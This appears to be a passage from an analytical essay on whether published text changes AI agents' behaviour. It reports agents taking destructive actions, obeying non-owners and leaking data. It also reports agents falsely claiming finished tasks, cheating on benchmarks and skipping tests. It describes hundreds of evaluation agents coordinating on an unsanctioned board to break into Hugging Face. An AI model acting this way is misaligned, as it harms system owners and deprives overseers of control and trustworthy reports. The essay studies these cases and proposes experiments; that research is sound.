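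This search could find only open attempts. Its list of phrases would match a demand to repost, but not a work log whose author skips three tests, even though another agent might read the log and do the same without saying so. Removing the spam, which included the token campaign, also removed half the data. If some agents joined that campaign because they had read about it, that would be a larger case of spread than any in the remaining half, though automated accounts seem a likelier explanation. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite an analysis which concluded that people using bots drove much of the site's apparently spontaneous behaviour.

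### Two weeks in a live laboratory

Observing what agents do after reading requires access to the machines they run on. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents set up in a live laboratory environment with persistent memory, email accounts, file systems, a command line and access to Discord, a chat service. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes in good faith and sometimes as adversaries. Its 11 case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the system. They also include unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another.

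In this study, the text came from researchers and fellow agents, and the agents almost certainly read it. The researchers also published the full log of the Discord conversations, so outsiders can trace which message came before which action. This record is much better than anything available for Moltbook. But the study was exploratory and describes representative cases of what could go wrong, so it doesn't estimate how often an unsafe practice spreads or how often an agent would have adopted it alone.

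It also describes several cases in which an agent reported that it had finished a task but the state of the system contradicted the report. This matters for every study that relies on agents' own accounts. A Moltbook post in which an agent claims to have followed some advice is weak evidence that it did, and an agent's silence is no better evidence that it didn't.

### Searches that turned into web pages

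Agents can also publish text unintentionally. The BrowseComp benchmark asks questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, so an agent may need many searches to answer one. In March 2026, an Anthropic post on the benchmark described how some online shops create a page for each query a visitor enters, even if no product matches it. The example given was a query about the date of an eighth-grader's first blog post in October 2006, which mentioned an anxiety attack while watching *The Ring*. The shop put the query into a page's address and title, presumably to attract people who search for unusual phrases. Search engines then index such pages.

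An agent thus wrote the text, a shop's software published it, and a later agent working on the same question might find it. The page contains no answer, but it can include a guess that the earlier agent was checking or show how that agent broke the question into parts, which makes the page a very short demonstration.

*Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*, a commentary on Anthropic's post, compares this to the way ants leave chemical trails that other ants follow and reinforce. Biologists call coordination through traces left in the environment stigmergy. Agents that face the same question tend to write similar queries, so the traces accumulate where the next agent is likely to look. According to the commentary, the traces should build up over time because every round of testing adds pages.

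According to the commentary, Anthropic's post doesn't give enough detail to tell whether later agents acted differently after finding these pages. One reader asked what an agent could do if it knew that another agent had searched for the same thing. The commentary suggests only that an agent might take the trace into account, or become more convinced that it is being tested.

Even if later agents did converge on the same searches, the traces might not have caused it. Unlike ants, which wander when they find no trail, copies of one model given the same question will often run similar searches without one. The trail exists only because their searches are similar.

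Anthropic has already run something close to the experiment needed here, but for another kind of contamination, leaked solutions. After improving its detection of cheating, it found 11 more BrowseComp questions that a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly, so they hadn't needed the leak for those eight. Because that count concerns leaked solutions, it probably wouldn't include an agent that only picked up a hint from an earlier query. But the same procedure would work for the shops' pages. Researchers could run each question with and without the pages in the search results, and compare the searches as well as the answers. They would need to filter out the pages by how the shops generate them, because, according to the commentary, Anthropic found that lists of blocked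 addresses weren't enough.

### A message board that nobody had approved

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

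The agents wrote and read the text in a busy channel, where each contributed nearly 60 messages or files on average. More than half of the agents then did something seriously harmful that nobody had asked them to do. Of all the public cases, this one has the most striking change in conduct and the largest number of readers.

It is much less clear that reading caused the attack. All the agents were in the same kind of evaluation, on breaking into systems, and probably ran on the same model or closely related ones. METR thought the attack was primarily an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and each agent had its own reason to want that. A thousand similar agents with the same incentive could arrive at similar plans separately, just as similar agents write similar search queries.

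Still, it's hard to see how hundreds of agents could have joined a common attack without learning of it somewhere, and the board is the obvious place. So the messages very likely mattered, though it's harder to tell how. Agents may have learned from them that an attack was under way. They may also have come to see the attack as normal because so many others were taking part. In the earlier experiments on teams of coding agents, one accepted cheat in a shared record led other agents to cheat, and there too it was difficult to separate the effect of learning that cheating worked from the effect of seeing it as the team's usual practice.

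About 58% of agents joined the attack, but measuring the transmission effect also requires the share that would have attacked with the board closed, which is unknown. The timing of events could help show whether the messages or the task drove the attack. If the messages did, agents should have joined soon after reading about it, and those that read nothing should mostly have stayed out. If the task did, an agent's decision should depend more on how far it had got with its own work. The roughly 500 agents that didn't join could also help, provided the records show which messages each had opened.

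The board also differed from the open web. An agent couldn't have come across it in the search results for an unrelated problem, and the messages came from agents doing the same job at the same time. Strangers' complaints in a forum thread are much less persuasive than messages like those. I would be surprised if an ordinary web page could get even a small fraction of 1,200 agents to do the same thing, and the July attack isn't evidence that it could.

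### From publication to changed conduct

The table shows how far each case gets along the chain. In every case, someone or something published the text, at least to a closed group.

| Case | Did a model read it? | Did its conduct change? | Was the text the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral seeds | Yes, after a user pasted it | Yes, in about half of Lopez's few trials | Plausible, with no control text |
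| The m/askmoltys invitation | Very likely, by some agents | Yes, they posted as it asked | Likely, unless their owners told them to |
| Crustafarianism | Very likely, by some agents | Some posted about it, and the number of installations is unknown | Unclear, because people spread it too |
| Shops' query pages | Possibly | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Yes | Yes, unsafe practices spread | Plausible, with no measured rates |
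| The July 2026 board | Yes | Yes, about 700 agents joined an attack | Probably in part, because the task was also a cause |

Conduct changed most clearly when the text reached the model from a user or from fellow agents. The shops' pages are the purest example of web text that an agent finds by itself, but they have the least evidence of any effect. Grok's surname remains the best public example of a deployed model being influenced by pages it found through its own search, and there only the model's answer changed.

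None of the cases shows a new habit carrying over to unrelated work, because nobody gave the affected models unrelated work and checked. A user whose chatbot has become a Spiral Persona could ask it to fix a failing build and see whether it skips the tests more often than the same model does in a fresh chat. Before shutting down its agents, OpenAI could have given the same ordinary coding task to those that joined the July attack and those that didn't.

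The companies that run search tools for agents could fill in the last column for ordinary web pages. Unlike outsiders, they can record which pages an agent opened and what it did next. They couldn't use these logs alone to separate a page's influence from the agent's reason for searching, since agents that open a page about skipping tests already have failing tests. But they could hide the page from a random half of the agents whose searches would have returned it, then compare how many in each half skip their tests.
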